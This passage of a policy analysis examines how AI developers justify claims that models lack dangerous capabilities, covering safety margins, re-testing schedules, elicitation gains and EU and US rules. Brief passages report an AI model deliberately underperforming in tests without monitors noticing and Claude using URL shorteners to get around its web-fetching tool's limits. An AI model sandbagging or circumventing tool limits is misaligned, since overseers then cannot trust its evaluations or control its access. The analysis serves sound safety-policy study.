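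The company matched its buffer to these intervals. It would choose early warning evaluations that it was confident a model would pass before coming within 6× effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, of a critical level. A model that failed them should therefore have been at least one interval away from that level.

Only the part of the rule about months has any effect on a model already in use. Effective compute describes how the developer trained the model, so it doesn't change when outsiders build a better scaffold.

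In October 2024, Anthropic extended this interval from three months to six. It would now carry out a comprehensive assessment after six months of accumulated post-training enhancements or a fourfold increase in effective compute. The company said that testing every three months had forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more thorough ones and better methods. The trade is reasonable, since a poor test repeated often may keep missing the same thing, but it also meant that a margin had to last twice as long.

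Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer in the same update. Testers instead had to match the effort they expected from potential adversaries and estimate informally how further scaling and research would affect the results. The company also replaced evaluations specified in advance with a requirement to argue that a model was "sufficiently far" from each threshold.

Neither Anthropic's nor Google DeepMind's 2026 policy ties re-testing to a fixed multiple of effective compute, so the distance between tests is now largely a matter of judgement. In version 3.4 of its policy, from July 2026, Anthropic promises a risk report every three to six months covering all its publicly deployed models. Google DeepMind tests a new frontier model before its first external release and considers further tests for later versions, depending on how much more capable they are. It may test more often or adjust its alert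 thresholds if faster progress makes the buffer inadequate.

### The inference in the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) says that if a model doesn't reach the alert threshold, the company "can assume" that models it develops before the next regular test will not reach the critical level either. This depends on approximate continuity, meaning that capabilities improve without sudden large jumps.

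The company used this inference to decide what to test. It had evaluated the March 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in four areas: cybersecurity, AI research, deceptive alignment, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. For a new version in May, it repeated only some of the cyber tests and relied on the March results for everything else. The March version had already crossed the alert threshold for one of the critical levels in cybersecurity.

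The condition for re-testing a deployed model can be adapted to this inference. With *A* as the alert threshold, *T* as the critical level, and *g* and *d* again as the largest monthly rise in scores and the months between tests, a model below *A* today guarantees that its successors will be below *T* at the next test if

*g* × *d* ≤ *T* − *A*

If progress doubles in speed, the developer has to test twice as often or double the distance between the thresholds. Testing becomes more frequent automatically if the interval is measured in effective compute rather than months, because faster progress brings the next test forward.

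An illustration in Anthropic's policy shows how the buffer a developer needs depends on the rate of progress. If training compute and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a year, effective compute grows ninefold, and at double that rate of progress it grows 81-fold. Between tests six months apart, effective compute would grow 3× at the slower rate and 9× at the faster one, so a 6× buffer would be large enough only at the slower rate.

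Google DeepMind's cyber alert seems to have worked as an early warning. The March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 21 of 48 challenges in a cybersecurity benchmark, and the May version solved 22. Versions up to early June solved 27, according to Google DeepMind's later technical report, *Gemini 2.5*. The company thought revisions in the next few months could reach the critical level, and it accelerated its work on mitigations. In February 2026 it released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had also crossed the cyber alert threshold but not the critical level, according to ConductAtlas, a website that monitors companies' documents. By the company's own assessment, then, the warning came well before the danger. However, one case in one area is a weak test, and it doesn't show what would happen if progress became much faster.

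The inference is also more cautious in the technical report. If a model is below the alert threshold, models are "unlikely" to reach the critical level before the next regular test, and the company also tests when it expects or sees exceptional progress. This extra testing helps with jumps from the company's own training runs, which it knows about in advance. It helps less with a released model, because outsiders do not have to tell the company about a new scaffold.

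The inference also does not directly cover improvements to a released model, since it concerns the models a developer builds next. Google DeepMind tested Gemini 2.5 with a simple scaffold that prompted the model to plan and let it run commands and Python scripts. The model had 10 to 50 attempts at each challenge, and one success counted as solving it. Even with that many attempts, an outsider with a much better scaffold might get more from the same model than these tests showed. The distance between *A* and *T* has to allow for both this and progress in training, so a buffer just large enough for new models is too small.

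### How evaluators allow for later elicitation

The Frontier Model Forum notes that elicitation techniques often improve rapidly after a new model's release, so a capability nobody could elicit at launch may become accessible months later. It recommends that developers leave "buffer room" for better techniques, treat their results as valid for a limited time, or both. A time limit is a compromise between relying on a margin and relying on monitoring, because the margin has to last only until the next assessment.

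Testers can reduce the uncertainty by doing some of the later work themselves. The Forum describes assessment-only versions of a model that refuse fewer requests and may have extra fine-tuning in the dangerous subject. It also advises testers to work out why a model failed. Poor prompting or a broken tool is easy to fix. Some limitations are harder to fix, but particular adversaries might overcome them in some settings. Others are fundamental constraints on the model. The cause of failure matters for the margin because one model can be much closer to a dangerous capability than another with the same score. If Model X failed 20 tasks only because its code runner kept crashing, a 15-point margin provides very little protection.

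For a model that improves only slightly on earlier ones, developers may be able to use previous assessments to estimate the gain from better elicitation. A bigger jump in capability calls for more experiments. Even then, some improvements are hard to anticipate. The Forum notes that an attacker could combine two models with complementary strengths. A margin measured on one model alone may not account for this.

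METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* takes a simpler approach. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote it as a template for developers whose models are well behind the best. These developers begin with cheap benchmarks. A model counts as safe with respect to catastrophic risk if it meets three conditions:

- its general abilities are below those of the best models of early 2024
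- it scores substantially lower than those models and human experts on tests related to dangerous capabilities
- its developer has not specially trained it on chemical or biological data

For the biology benchmark BioLP-Bench, the template lists scores of 38.4% for an average expert, 33% for OpenAI's o1 and 20% for its older GPT-4o. It leaves the threshold blank for the developer to fill in, but says it should be significantly below these scores. A wide gap between the threshold and the scores makes sense because simple benchmarks are only an approximate guide to dangerous abilities.

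A model that fails any of the conditions needs more thorough testing, including the kind of effort a malicious actor with full access to its weights might make. The developer repeats this process for any model with at least four times the effective compute of the last one tested, and at least every six months to account for new enhancements. METR also suggests publishing both the scores below which the developer is confident that a model lacks the dangerous capability and the scores it would expect from a model that has it. Outsiders could then see how large a margin the developer had left and argue about whether it was enough.

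### How large should the margin be?

The main objection is that nobody knows how large a margin is needed to cover future enhancements. When Anthropic removed its 6× buffer, it said the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict confidently the precise buffer it should require. The Frontier Model Forum similarly advises developers to treat projections of how capabilities will evolve as indicative only. If a developer relies only on a margin that is too small, the claim may become false without anybody finding out, while too large a margin will lead the developer to hold back or restrict models that would not have become dangerous.

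Uncertainty also gives developers room to change their thresholds. When a model crosses an alert threshold, Google DeepMind's 2026 framework allows the company to update that threshold if it judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. This is sensible if the original threshold was too cautious, but it also lets the company reduce the margin just when the margin starts to constrain it. The 2025 model card described alert thresholds as "significantly below" the critical levels, whereas the 2026 framework describes them as "marginally earlier". Neither document quantifies the distance, so it is hard to tell whether the margin has changed or only the wording.

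A defender of this view can reply that monitoring requires a similar estimate, because the schedule for re-testing depends on how quickly scores could rise and how much the last test missed. Uncertainty about these quantities is a reason to widen the margin rather than drop it. Developers can also learn from how much enhancements have added to earlier models. METR's reference point, models from early 2024, is useful because people have had more than two years to build better scaffolds for them. If those models are still not dangerous with the best scaffolds available, a much weaker model probably isn't either.

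This reply is convincing for models well behind the frontier. The newest models have no comparable history of outsiders trying to improve them, and some already score close to the dangerous level or above it. A developer that insists on the margin would have to stop claiming that these models lack the capability and rely on safeguards instead, even if its own tests had not yet shown them to be dangerous.

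## The view that testing cannot support an inability claim for long

Some researchers doubt that tests can support an inability claim, even when a model scores well below the dangerous level. They argue that it is much harder to show that a model can't do something than to show that it can, and that people keep finding ways to get more out of a model after release. If they are right, developers of capable models should plan for the possibility that their models are dangerous and rely on safeguards, security and defences outside the company. Anthropic and OpenAI have already taken this approach in releasing several models, though only for particular dangers.

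### The lower-bound argument

Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, point out that a model that breaks into a practice system can do at least that much, so testers have a lower bound on its ability. An inability claim needs an upper bound, because it means that nobody in the relevant group can get the model to the dangerous level. A failed attempt shows only that one method didn't work, and Barnett and Thiergart see no principled way to tell whether the testers have found the best method.

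In the GPT-4 Turbo example, the new scaffold raised the model's score from 5% to 100% when the model had several attempts, so the first score was not an upper limit on its capability.

They also worry about in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a skill from material in its prompt. A model that narrowly fails at every component of an attack may look safe in separate tests, yet reach the required level once its prompt includes a few worked examples.

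The argument also casts doubt on alert thresholds, because the weaker "precursor" abilities that should trigger an alert might appear at the same time as the dangerous ones. Barnett and Thiergart note that a better elicitation method could raise both at once. One new scaffold could therefore push a model already in use past both the alert threshold and the danger level on the same day.

### Where the argument holds and where it goes too far

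The logic is sound, since no number of failed attempts can prove that a model lacks a capability. But a developer needs only good evidence that the claim is true, and Barnett and Thiergart go further than the logic supports when they say that tests do not provide strong evidence of a lack of capability.

The strength of the evidence depends on how likely the testers were to succeed if the model was capable. Suppose that, before testing, there is a 20% chance that a technical non-expert could get Model X to the danger level. If the testers would have discovered this 95% of the time, their failure lowers the chance to about 1%. If they would have discovered it only half the time, the chance is still 11%. Nobody knows the true detection rate, but this is not a fundamental limit, because testers could estimate the rate from how often earlier tests missed abilities that users later found.

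Barnett and Thiergart concede much of this for misuse. Like Redwood Research, they accept that tests can work in principle if testers are better than attackers at drawing out dangerous capabilities. Testers are likely to be better than amateurs but less likely to be better than governments, and they lose most of their advantage if the weights leak or the developer publishes them. Barnett and Thiergart thought it extremely likely that the evaluations of 2024 missed important threats or failed to draw out models' full capabilities, and they may well have been right. But GPT-4 Turbo's 5% came from a test without the later scaffold, so it is a poor guide to what a determined red team would miss. The claim in the 2024 cyber template is about amateurs with $1,000, the case where the lower-bound argument is weakest.

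This view is much stronger for a misaligned model acting on its own. A human attacker can use only the abilities that people draw out of the model, whereas the model might use some that no tester found. The model might also underperform deliberately in tests. Testers can sometimes counter this by training it on examples of good performance, but they have no examples of attacks that humans haven't discovered. OpenAI found that when researchers pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade monitoring, it could underperform in tests without the monitors noticing. This doesn't show that the model did so in its capability tests, but it makes a low score from such a model harder to trust.

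Barnett and Thiergart admit that they have no adequate replacement for evaluations as the main basis for safety. Their preliminary suggestions include stronger security, and outside auditors with the same access to models as the developer's own staff. They also want red lines set much more conservatively than would be necessary if tests were reliable, with a commitment to halt development when a model crosses one. Such red lines amount to a very large safety margin, so in practice their position is closer to that of people who would build in a margin than their theoretical argument suggests.

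### Gains that do not come from the model

The lower-bound argument mostly concerns what testers miss during testing. Goemans, Altman and colleagues explain why the problem may get worse after release. Nine of the paper's eleven authors work at Google DeepMind, which uses inability arguments itself, and the other two work at the Centre for the Governance of AI.

Model-level governance covers measures that depend on what a particular model can do, such as testing it for dangerous capabilities or training it to refuse requests. These measures work well when a model's abilities come mainly from the computation and data used to train it. Few companies can afford the largest training runs, so regulators and safety teams know which companies to watch. Software built around a model is far cheaper to develop, and the model's developers cannot foresee everything that outsiders will build.

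Goemans, Altman and colleagues identify three ways model-level governance can deteriorate. Developers may find it harder to discover what their models can do, they may find it harder to block the dangerous abilities they discover, or the harm from missing an ability may grow. The paper concentrates on discovery and argues that pre-release elicitation alone may become "structurally inefficient". Testers pay for every scaffold they build and every long run they try, and users will keep trying new combinations long after the testers have stopped.

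**Inference gain**, the improvement a model gets from extra computation when it runs, lets a small model match a larger one within limits. This narrows the gap between open-weight models and the best hosted ones. If an attacker can get the same result by running a weaker, unguarded model with more computation, they may not need to jailbreak a hosted one, and safeguards on the strongest models protect the public less.

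**Systems gain** is the capability added by what people build around a model. Goemans, Altman and colleagues acknowledge that it is not usually dangerous. They expect simple tools to add less as models improve, while complex systems with many steps and tools may add more. Their example of misuse is a scaffold that a Chinese state-sponsored group built around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, in autumn 2025. If they are right about complex systems, a margin wide enough for one generation of models could be too narrow for the next. The paper suggests this is possible but does not measure it.

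**Asset gain**, which comes from restricted data or hardware, is available to only a few actors, so it does little to weaken a claim about amateurs. But it makes a claim about a government almost impossible to test without that government's help.

They also describe gains that may matter more later: putting models in robots, letting them keep learning, and deploying so many that they affect one another in ways no test of a single model could predict. Continual learning would be a particular problem for an inability claim because it usually changes the weights during use, so the deployed model would gradually become different from the one the developer tested.

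### A standard based on the actor

Goemans, Altman and colleagues think the absolute limit of a model's capabilities is increasingly hard to establish. They would base the standard for elicitation on what an actor with given resources can elicit over a given timespan, which is also the question behind the formula for the inability claim. This partly answers Barnett and Thiergart, because testers can match an amateur's budget even though they cannot try every possible method.

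However, "timespan" could mean either how long the attacker works or how far into the future the claim extends. An amateur with $1,000 and several weeks in 2028 will have the public scaffolds of 2028, and $1,000 may buy more computation than it does now. If a developer specifies the attacker's resources but not the date, its claim can become false even if the attacker gains no money or skill. Goemans, Altman and colleagues accept that even their standard may not let developers anticipate everything.

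To improve the estimate, Goemans, Altman and colleagues suggest that developers share elicitation methods with one another or work with national security agencies that hold restricted assets. They also suggest forecasting the "capability overhang", the abilities that a model has but testers have not yet drawn out. Forecasting looks most promising for inference gain, where researchers have begun to find regular relationships between computation and performance. It is harder for scaffolds and hardest for restricted assets, where even the present gain is difficult to estimate. They do not think safety decisions can yet rely heavily on these forecasts.

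### Oversight beyond the model

The rest of their proposals would make safety depend less on the developer's estimate. Under system governance, a company whose product makes a model much more capable, such as a third-party coding agent, would run its own tests and add its own safeguards. Finding the few products that matter among thousands would be difficult. Entity governance covers how a whole organisation manages risk, and might, for example, require an extra review before a company lets a model reason for longer. It works poorly for open-weight models, and licensing requirements could favour large companies.

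Agent governance would limit what AI agents can access, give them identifiers so investigators can trace their actions, and test how groups of agents behave. Cloud governance would ask computing providers to look for misuse. If a classifier flagged dangerous content from a customer whose computing use had also risen sharply, the provider might have grounds to inspect selected logs. Privacy law is an obstacle to this monitoring, and hacking with AI may not use enough extra computation to be noticed.

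Societal resilience covers defences that work even if all this oversight fails. For example, US policy calls for federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. Screening can stop an attacker whether or not anyone knew that the attacker's model could help, so it doesn't depend on a correct inability claim.

Goemans, Altman and colleagues also consider the objection that these alternatives are premature and would spread limited resources over a patchwork of weak schemes. They reply that preparations should begin before model-level governance has demonstrably failed. This is a good reason to research the alternatives, but it doesn't show that any of them would work. For instance, a provider cannot monitor someone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware. Goemans, Altman and colleagues themselves recommend adding to model-level governance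 and say that testing will remain important.

### Treating a model as capable without proof

Developers have several times found that their tests no longer ruled out a dangerous capability, and have applied the safeguards meant for a model with that capability before establishing that their model had it.

Anthropic did this in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. Its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) are sets of protections that get stricter as models become more dangerous. A model needs ASL-3 if it can significantly help people with a basic science background to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 was far enough below this threshold not to need ASL-3, but its improvement suggested that later models would soon approach the threshold. The company decided to prepare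 the protections early, partly to start improving them.

Opus 4 then did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of the proxy tasks, and some outside testers said it was qualitatively different from any model they had tested. Anthropic still hadn't determined whether the model needed ASL-3. It said such judgements take longer as models approach a threshold, and it kept the option of returning to the weaker protections. Applying ASL-3 as a precaution therefore had a commercial advantage as well as a safety one, because the company could release Opus 4 without waiting for a definite answer.

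OpenAI made a similar decision about biology that summer. In its framework, a model has "High" capability if it can meaningfully help novices with basic training to create biological or chemical threats. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, published on 18 June 2025, the company said that it expected upcoming models to reach this level and that it considered it unacceptable to wait for a biological incident before choosing safeguards.

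On 17 July OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and run code, and treated it as High without definitive evidence that it was. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports mixed evidence. The model scored below the median expert's 42% on a test of fixing laboratory protocols, and biologists thought inexperienced users would still need practical skills. But it correctly answered four of ten very hard questions that relied on searching the literature, against an average of 1.5 for OpenAI's earlier o3. OpenAI reasoned that its previous models were already close to High, and that several small improvements could together bring a model to that level. This is a sensible precaution against a series of releases in which every model passes because it is only slightly better than the last.

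GPT-5 scored 27% on a set of capture-the-flag cybersecurity challenges in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). In December OpenAI said that it was planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach the High level in cybersecurity too.

GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February 2026, was the first model OpenAI treated that way. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes three benchmarks that test finding and exploiting flaws, attacking a simulated network, and doing such work consistently. Passing all three was necessary for High capability but not sufficient, because the simulated networks lacked active defenders and the other tests covered only narrow skills. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three, so OpenAI could no longer rule out High capability.

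The decision about the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, is more open to question. OpenAI had judged that it fell short of High because it was not consistent enough. On the benchmark OpenAI used for consistency, GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87% and its successor 90%, a gap that a user with a good scaffold might have closed. The scores show how weak the evidence for an inability claim can be just before a developer drops the claim, though they do not show that GPT-5.2-Codex was dangerous.

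By 9 July 2026, OpenAI was treating even the fastest and cheapest of its three new models as High in both cybersecurity and biology, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

The same problem arose with Astra at the Critical level. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. It paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. In one test, the model took 29 hours to find new flaws in a browser and exploit them. Experts then found that the test browser lacked some protections, and Astra adapted the attack to the official version in another 12 hours, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Irregular, an outside security company, saw no successful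 attacks on fully hardened targets, so the evidence was mixed. OpenAI had tightened its controls more than three weeks before it reached a firm conclusion, which is a point in favour of acting early.

Google DeepMind (2025) also describes applying safeguards before models reach its critical levels. In April 2026, the company added "tracked capability levels" for some domains to its framework.

Each of these companies dropped one inability claim but relied on another about a higher level of danger. Anthropic determined that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4, and OpenAI put the GPT-5.6 models below High for AI self-improvement and Astra below Critical in biology. In one of the tests behind the Astra judgement, the model had to predict whether altered viral shells would assemble properly. OpenAI reported a score of 0.528, against a provisional threshold of 0.600. Astra's scores on three newer biology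 tests were further from their thresholds, but OpenAI said those thresholds were difficult to set and that it expected to revise them.

Precaution also has drawbacks. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and warned that its safety checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work by people defending computer systems. For a developer that wants to publish a model's weights, treating the model as capable may mean not publishing them, since users can remove the safeguards. It makes little sense to take such precautions with every small model just because no test can prove that a model lacks a capability. The case for them gets stronger as a model approaches a dangerous level, or as the possible harm grows.

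### The factual questions that divide the three views

People who favour monitoring, people who favour a wide margin and people who would treat capable models as dangerous often agree on the weaknesses of testing but disagree about how serious they are. Their seriousness depends largely on the answers to eight questions.

1. **What must developers watch after release?** Monitoring can keep a claim valid only if somebody does it, and rules or company policies may require less than the method needs.
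2. **How much capability do scaffolds, fine-tuning and inference compute add?** A fixed margin can absorb small, steady gains. Large or sudden ones would support treating a model as capable from the start.
3. **How far do new tools and access change what the developer tested?** If the important changes are ones the developer makes itself, it can test them before launch. If users can make them, it may find out too late.
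4. **What do comparable models reveal about a deployed model?** If gains usually carry over from one model to another, public results can give useful warnings. Otherwise the developer has to repeat the tests on its own model.
5. **How quickly and reliably can people check a report of an unexpected dangerous capability?** The slower the check, the stronger the case for restricting the model before it is complete.
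6. **What can anyone still observe once the weights are public?** Monitoring is of limited use if most modified copies are invisible and nobody can withdraw them.
7. **Can trends predict when an inability claim will become false?** A reliable date would let a developer set an expiry for the claim, with a margin just wide enough to last until then.
8. **Can monitoring make up for a thin margin?** It can if warnings arrive early enough for the developer to act. If they tend to arrive after the model has passed the danger level, the developer needs a wider margin or safeguards that are already in place.

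## What current rules and company policies require developers to watch

Monitoring a released model takes staff and money, and the developer may not like the results, so whether anyone does it depends partly on what laws and company policies require. The Safety and Security chapter of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has the most detailed requirements and comes closest to a legal list of post-release indicators. US state laws and the companies' own policies contain much less about models already in use.

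### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as the risk that a model helps people carry out large cyberattacks or make biological weapons. Independent experts drafted a code of practice that sets out one way to comply. It is voluntary, and companies that don't sign it can prove compliance by other means, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

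The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The experts who led work on the safety chapter assumed that the chapter would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. In a statement published with the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that the threshold might cover hundreds of models within a few years.

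Signatories must assess a model's risks throughout its life, not only before release. Under Measure 1.2, they run "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests, at trigger points that they choose and justify in advance. They can define these points by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, inference compute or affordances. Several of these factors can change while the weights stay fixed. Model X's developer might promise to repeat its 100 tasks every three months, before adding any tool, and whenever it doubles the computation that users can buy for a task.

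The lighter tests have a serious weakness, which is that they don't have to meet the elicitation standard for full evaluations. In a full evaluation, testers must be at least as good at elicitation as the relevant attackers, and must give the model tools like those it will have in use. If Model X's developer keeps using its original scaffold in the lighter tests, it may record 25% every three months while outsiders with a better scaffold get 38%.

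Measure 3.1 requires developers to gather information that isn't about their own model. The suggested methods include market analyses of what other models can do, reviews of past incidents, interviews with experts, and forecasts of trends in computing and algorithms. A developer that used all of these methods would probably hear about a comparable model that had passed its test suite. But the methods are only examples, so a developer could arguably rely on literature reviews and skip market analysis.

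### Monitoring after release

Measure 3.5 requires "post-market monitoring" to find out whether a risk may have become unacceptable and whether the company needs to update its report to the regulator. The Code gives eleven examples of methods, which companies must take into account but don't all have to adopt. They draw on four kinds of source:

- **Users and the public:** feedback, anonymous reporting channels, incident forms, rewards for finding flaws, and regular conversations with the people a model affects
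- **Public sources:** leaderboards and community-run tests, software repositories, known malware, forums and social media
- **The company's own records:** usage logs analysed in ways that protect privacy, breaches of the model's terms of use, and reasoning that the model produces but outsiders can't see
- **Researchers:** support for academics and others who study the model

The 2024 cyber template uses leaderboards and software repositories to find better elicitation methods, whereas the Code mentions monitoring repositories for "patterns of use". A company searching GitHub for malware written with its model could miss a new scaffold that doubles the model's score.

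Companies must also check police and media reports, research papers and incident databases for serious incidents. A company has two days to file an initial report after learning that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days if it was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. Such incidents are lagging indicators, so they can show that an inability claim was false but rarely give a warning in time.

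The Code's requirement to give outside evaluators free access may be more useful. Evaluators must get access to the most capable version of the model on the market, its chain of thought if it has one, and the version with the fewest safeguards. That last version matters for an inability claim because an evaluator with only the public version may measure how often the model refuses rather than what it can do. The company can't retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and it normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. The company chooses the evaluators but must publish its selection criteria.

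### The required safety margin

Measure 4.1 requires companies to divide each of four major risks into measurable tiers based on what a model can do: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each risk, they must include at least one tier that the model has not reached. In effect, every signatory has to claim that its model lacks some capability related to each risk, even if the signatory relies mainly on safeguards.

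When a company decides whether a risk is acceptable, it must include a safety margin that accounts for uncertainties such as capability improvements after the assessment and under-elicitation during it. These two uncertainties correspond to the two parts of the gap in the formula for the inability claim.

The Code doesn't set a size for the margin, but it suggests considering how accurate similar assessments were in the past. Suppose the developer of Model X re-tested three older models and found that each had gained 6 to 12 percentage points in the year after release. A 15-point margin would then look reasonable for one year but not for two. A company can make this comparison only if it re-tests its old models.

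### When a company must update its report

Before release, each signatory sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these rules. The report must explain why the model's risks are acceptable and list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's scheming case wanted something close to this list. Model X's developer could write that its justification fails if any public scaffold takes the model above 35%, which would work as a safety performance indicator. But the Code doesn't require a number, so a condition like "a substantial increase in capability" might be enough.

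Under Measure 7.6, the company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. One such ground is that a condition on its own list has come true. The Code gives four other examples:

- the model's capabilities or affordances change materially, for instance through further training, additional tools or more inference compute
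- people start using the model differently or build it into new systems
- a serious incident or near miss involves the model or a similar one
- new developments cast doubt on how well the tests predict real behaviour, or testing methods improve materially

A new scaffold from outside the company could fall under the second or fourth of these, but the deadline would be looser than for a change the company makes itself. The developer of Model X must complete a new assessment and update the report before making a web browser available, but if someone outside the company publishes a scaffold, the developer has "a reasonable amount of time" after it becomes aware of the grounds for an update. The looser deadline is hard to avoid because the developer had no chance to test the outside scaffold in advance, but the report may be wrong until it is updated.

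Companies must also update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months. A company can skip the update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report, if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with one that has already been through the process, or if the company will release a more capable model within a month.

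The exemption for unchanged models is the most worrying for inability claims. Better elicitation can raise what users get from a model even when its weights and tools stay the same, but a company might assume that its capabilities haven't changed. The company can only check this by testing the model again, which the exemption seems to excuse it from doing. Older models also lose the six-month deadline once they are no longer among the company's most capable, even if millions of people still use them, though the other grounds for an update continue to apply.

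Outsiders may not be able to tell whether a company has met these requirements, because it has to publish only a summary of its Model Report, and only if that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

### Signatories and enforcement

The European Commission lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. The list does not include Meta or the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot.

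The Commission gained the power to request information, examine models and order recalls on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) explains that enforcement begins only in 2027 for models already on the market when the rules took effect in August 2025. The Commission must therefore wait longest to enforce the rules on the oldest models, which outsiders have had the most time to improve. By early December 2026, there was no public sign that the Commission had used these powers to make a developer re-test a released model.

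### State laws in the US

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework. A company that violates its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The law also requires an annual review of the framework, and a new public report when the company releases a substantially modified version of a model. The framework describes how the company decides whether a modification is substantial. A scaffold built by someone outside the company doesn't modify the model, so it would not trigger a new report.

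New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach and is due to take effect in January 2027. It gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California generally allows 15 days. Neither law sets an interval for re-testing a released model. California law would bind a company to any promise of frequent re-testing in its framework, which gives companies a reason not to make such a promise.

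### Company policies on re-testing

Anthropic's policy has the clearest timetable of the three leading companies. Its risk reports, due every three to six months, must describe the models' capabilities as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. It makes no such promise when a new scaffold makes an existing model more capable, so the public might not learn about the improvement until the next regular report.

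The policy also doesn't require every report to include fresh tests of every model. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) claims that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and lists as a limitation that these capabilities might be stronger than the company believes. Its analysis of misalignment in high-stakes settings is almost 60 pages long before the appendix, but the section on models other than Mythos 5 and a model called Model 2 is about a page. That may be enough if the other models are clearly weaker, but it leaves little room for new evidence about each of them.

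Anthropic sometimes publishes findings between these reports. In October, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described cases in which Claude used URL-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. The company said the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact. They are still useful field indicators, because a safety case that relied on those limits would have understated what the model could reach.

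In *The Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind aims to detect dangerous capability levels "throughout the model lifecycle" but leaves the decision to re-test later versions largely to its own judgement. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the April 2026 version, calls it an improvement overall but criticises its thin section on governance and limited external accountability.

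OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ties new assessments to specific events rather than a fixed schedule. Version 2, from April 2025, covers new frontier models and significant changes to how the company deploys an existing one, such as allowing fine-tuning or releasing the weights. This is a sensible way to catch changes that OpenAI makes itself, but it is less effective at catching gradual improvements by users, because no single event would prompt a new assessment.

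### How the companies' commitments scored

In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria based on risk management in other industries. The median overall score was 18%, and Anthropic had the highest, at 34%. Several of the criteria concern monitoring:

| Criterion | Highest score | Companies at 10% or below |
|---|---|---|
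| Says how often the company will evaluate its models | Anthropic, 100% | 7 |
| Accounts for enhancements after training | Anthropic and Microsoft, 50% | 7 |
| Tracks outside changes, such as cheaper elicitation | Google DeepMind, 50% | 10 |
| Has a process for spotting new kinds of risk after release | Meta and Cohere, 50% | 9 |

Anthropic's 100% is out of date because it applied to a policy the company replaced in February 2026. That policy set intervals in both time and compute. Microsoft promised to re-evaluate models at least every six months to account for advances in fine-tuning and tools, which was closer to what is needed to support an inability claim.

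The scores measure written promises, and a company may do more or less than it promises. But the low scores for tracking outside changes cast doubt on the view that monitoring can keep a claim valid, because a developer that watches only its own model won't know when attackers' methods have become cheaper or better.

### Duties to watch and duties to act

The EU Code imposes a duty to monitor a model and a separate duty to act on the results. Under Measure 4.2, a company may go ahead with developing a model or making it available only if the risks are acceptable. If they are not, or if the company can foresee that they soon won't be, it must restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risks again. Because the measure covers foreseeable risks, it can require action while a claim that the model lacks a dangerous capability is still true.

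However, the Code's standard is the risk a model poses, not its capability alone. If Model X passed 40%, its developer could keep it on the market by showing that filters and monitoring made the remaining risk acceptable. With its inability claim no longer valid, the developer would rely on a different safety argument, as OpenAI did when it released GPT-6 Astra.

SB 53 mostly requires companies to follow their own frameworks, which commit them more firmly to monitoring their models than to acting on what they find. OpenAI's framework commits it to halting development at the Critical level until safeguards are ready, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that the framework didn't address withdrawing a model already in use. Anthropic must explain in its risk reports whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, but it firmly commits to delaying development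 and deployment only in certain circumstances, such as when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* praises the reports for their transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

Neither the Code nor Anthropic's policy sets a fixed number of days within which a developer must restrict a model after a bad test result. The margin must cover both the time between tests and the time the developer takes to respond. Under the earlier assumptions about Model X, its developer has less than five months to re-test and respond, so the Code's six-month interval would be too long even if the developer responded instantly.

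## How much capability is added by scaffolds, fine-tuning and inference compute

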